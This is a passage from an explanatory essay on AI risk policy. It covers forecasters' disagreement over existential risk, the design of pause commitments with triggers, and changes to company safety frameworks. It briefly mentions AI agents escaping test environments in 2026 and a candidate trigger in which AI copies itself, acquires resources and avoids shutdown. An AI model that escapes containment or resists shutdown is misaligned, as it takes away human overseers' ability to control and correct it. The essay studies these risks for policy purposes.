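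President Trump gave more weight to the downsides of restraint. Axios reported his claim that a strong, smart president was the only guardrail AI needed, and the Associated Press reported his vow never to "stifle" the technology. Yet on 29 September he and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and does not change the rewards for being first.

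In 2026, as in 2015, the participants could agree on checks that let the work continue. The checks had become much more demanding, and some companies had voluntarily paused parts of their work. But there was still no agreement on a measure that would make every developer slow down at the same time.

### What do sceptics and the worried disagree about?

People might agree on stronger measures if they agreed on the danger. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the results of the Forecasting Research Institute's attempt in April and May 2023 to bring two groups closer to agreement.

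The researchers recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, and two experts. The concerned group were all experts. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

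| | Sceptics (median) | Concerned (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI better than humans at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

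The two groups hardly moved towards each other, and some of the concerned participants who became less worried gave other reasons, such as that politicians had begun to take an interest in AI. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Nor did they disagree about whether very capable AI would arrive this century.

The concerned participants expected AI to surpass humans in every relevant way much sooner than the sceptics did, and thought it more likely that AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction. The sceptics thought it would remain hard for even an advanced AI to kill everyone, and they trusted society more to respond in time.

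These estimates reflected different habits of thought. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The sceptics had good reason to distrust long arguments, since a prediction based on one has few chances to fail visibly along the way, but slow change in the past is weak evidence about a technology with no close precedent.

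Participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might bring them together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Even so, learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a sceptic who starts at 1%. An alarming answer to a fairly informative question would raise her estimate only to about 3.4%, and a reassuring one would lower it to about 0.4%.

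The escapes by AI agents in 2026 resemble the demonstrations that sceptics said would change their views. But breaking out of a test environment is not the same as surviving outside it and resisting shutdown. Nobody has repeated the study with the same participants. The study also can't show how common either view is, because it had only 22 participants and the organisers chose most of them because they disagreed.

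*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a newer survey of 111 AI experts, points to a different cause. The experts who knew least about safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Reading more might make them worry more, but people who already worry are also more likely to read about safety. The sceptics in the 2023 study spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and barely changed their estimates, so information alone is unlikely to close the gap.

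The gap between the two groups' estimates matters for policy only when a measure would do enough harm. One sceptic in that study thought the gap should hardly matter, because a 1% chance and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity dies are both far too high and call for the same response. But suppose a measure would remove a tenth of the risk, and an existential catastrophe would kill all eight billion people. The measure would prevent 960,000 expected deaths at the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%, and 160 million at the concerned group's 20%. Both groups should support it if it would delay medicine enough to cause 100,000 deaths, but they should disagree if the delays would cause five million.

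### Can people agree in advance when to stop?

People who disagree about the odds can still agree on a commitment that names a trigger. They only have to agree on what they would do if a certain danger appeared, not on how dangerous AI is now. Suppose developers promise to pause for a year if an evaluator finds that a model can copy itself and resist shutdown, and the pause would mean a loss of 4 units. A sceptic who puts the chance of this finding at 2% expects a loss of 0.08 units from the promise. Someone who puts it at 50% expects a loss of 2 units, but also expects the promise to prevent a great deal of harm.

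The promise works only if the trigger would persuade both of them that a pause was worthwhile. In the example with 1,000 units at stake, a pause that removes a tenth of the risk is worthwhile once the risk exceeds 4%. A sceptic whose estimate rose only from 1% to 3.4% would still oppose it. A more alarming trigger might persuade her, but the more alarming it is, the more likely a disaster is to come first. People who expect a sudden takeoff therefore trust triggers less than people who expect warning signs.

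Anthropic made a promise of this kind in 2023, when it pledged in its first Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training more powerful models if their abilities outran its safeguards. It replaced the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

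One reasonable argument for the change is that a careful company that stops while equally capable rivals continue may give up its influence without making a catastrophe any less likely. The new condition also resembles Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, in which the leading team takes more care the further ahead it is. But the model describes how teams behave when they fail to cooperate. If three companies are level and each will pause only when it is well ahead, none of them will pause, even if all three would prefer to stop together.

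A company can avoid this problem by making its promise depend on what its rivals do. Suppose a company would lose 10 units by pausing alone but gain 3 if all three companies paused. It could promise to stop as soon as the other two made the same promise and accepted inspection. It would lose nothing until they did, and then the promise would be worth keeping. Altman's offer to match Anthropic's evaluators shows that companies can respond to one another like this, though it involved a much smaller sacrifice than a pause would. In some countries, competition law might prevent rivals from agreeing to limit their work unless the government allowed it.

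The episode also shows how easily a company can withdraw a promise it made to itself. When Anthropic wrote its first policy, a pause was a distant possibility. By 2026, it might have cost the company billions of dollars in revenue. Any voluntary trigger for a pause is most likely to be met when pausing is most expensive, which is also when the company has the most reason to rewrite it. A law or a contract with an outside body would be harder to change, but that would also make a badly chosen trigger harder to correct.

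Anthropic still paused after dropping the pledge. Later in 2026 it held back several parts of its training, though no published trigger required it to. A company that is free to decide when to pause may respond to dangers nobody foresaw, but outsiders can't predict when it will stop, and rivals can't count on it to stop when they decide whether to do the same.

A commitment to caution has to specify the response as clearly as the trigger. OpenAI's safety framework sets levels of dangerous ability, and in September 2026 the company said that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, with its most powerful hacking abilities restricted. The company treated the level as a reason for stronger safeguards, although someone else could have assumed that "Critical" meant "stop".

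Finally, a commitment has to specify who decides whether the trigger has been met and what would allow work to resume. Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group in their study would learn a lot from seeing its own peers change their minds. An evaluator that only one side trusts would therefore have trouble persuading the other, whether that means convincing sceptics that it is time to stop or worried people that it is safe to resume. Both sides would need to choose the evaluator, and the tests that would end a pause, before they knew the results.
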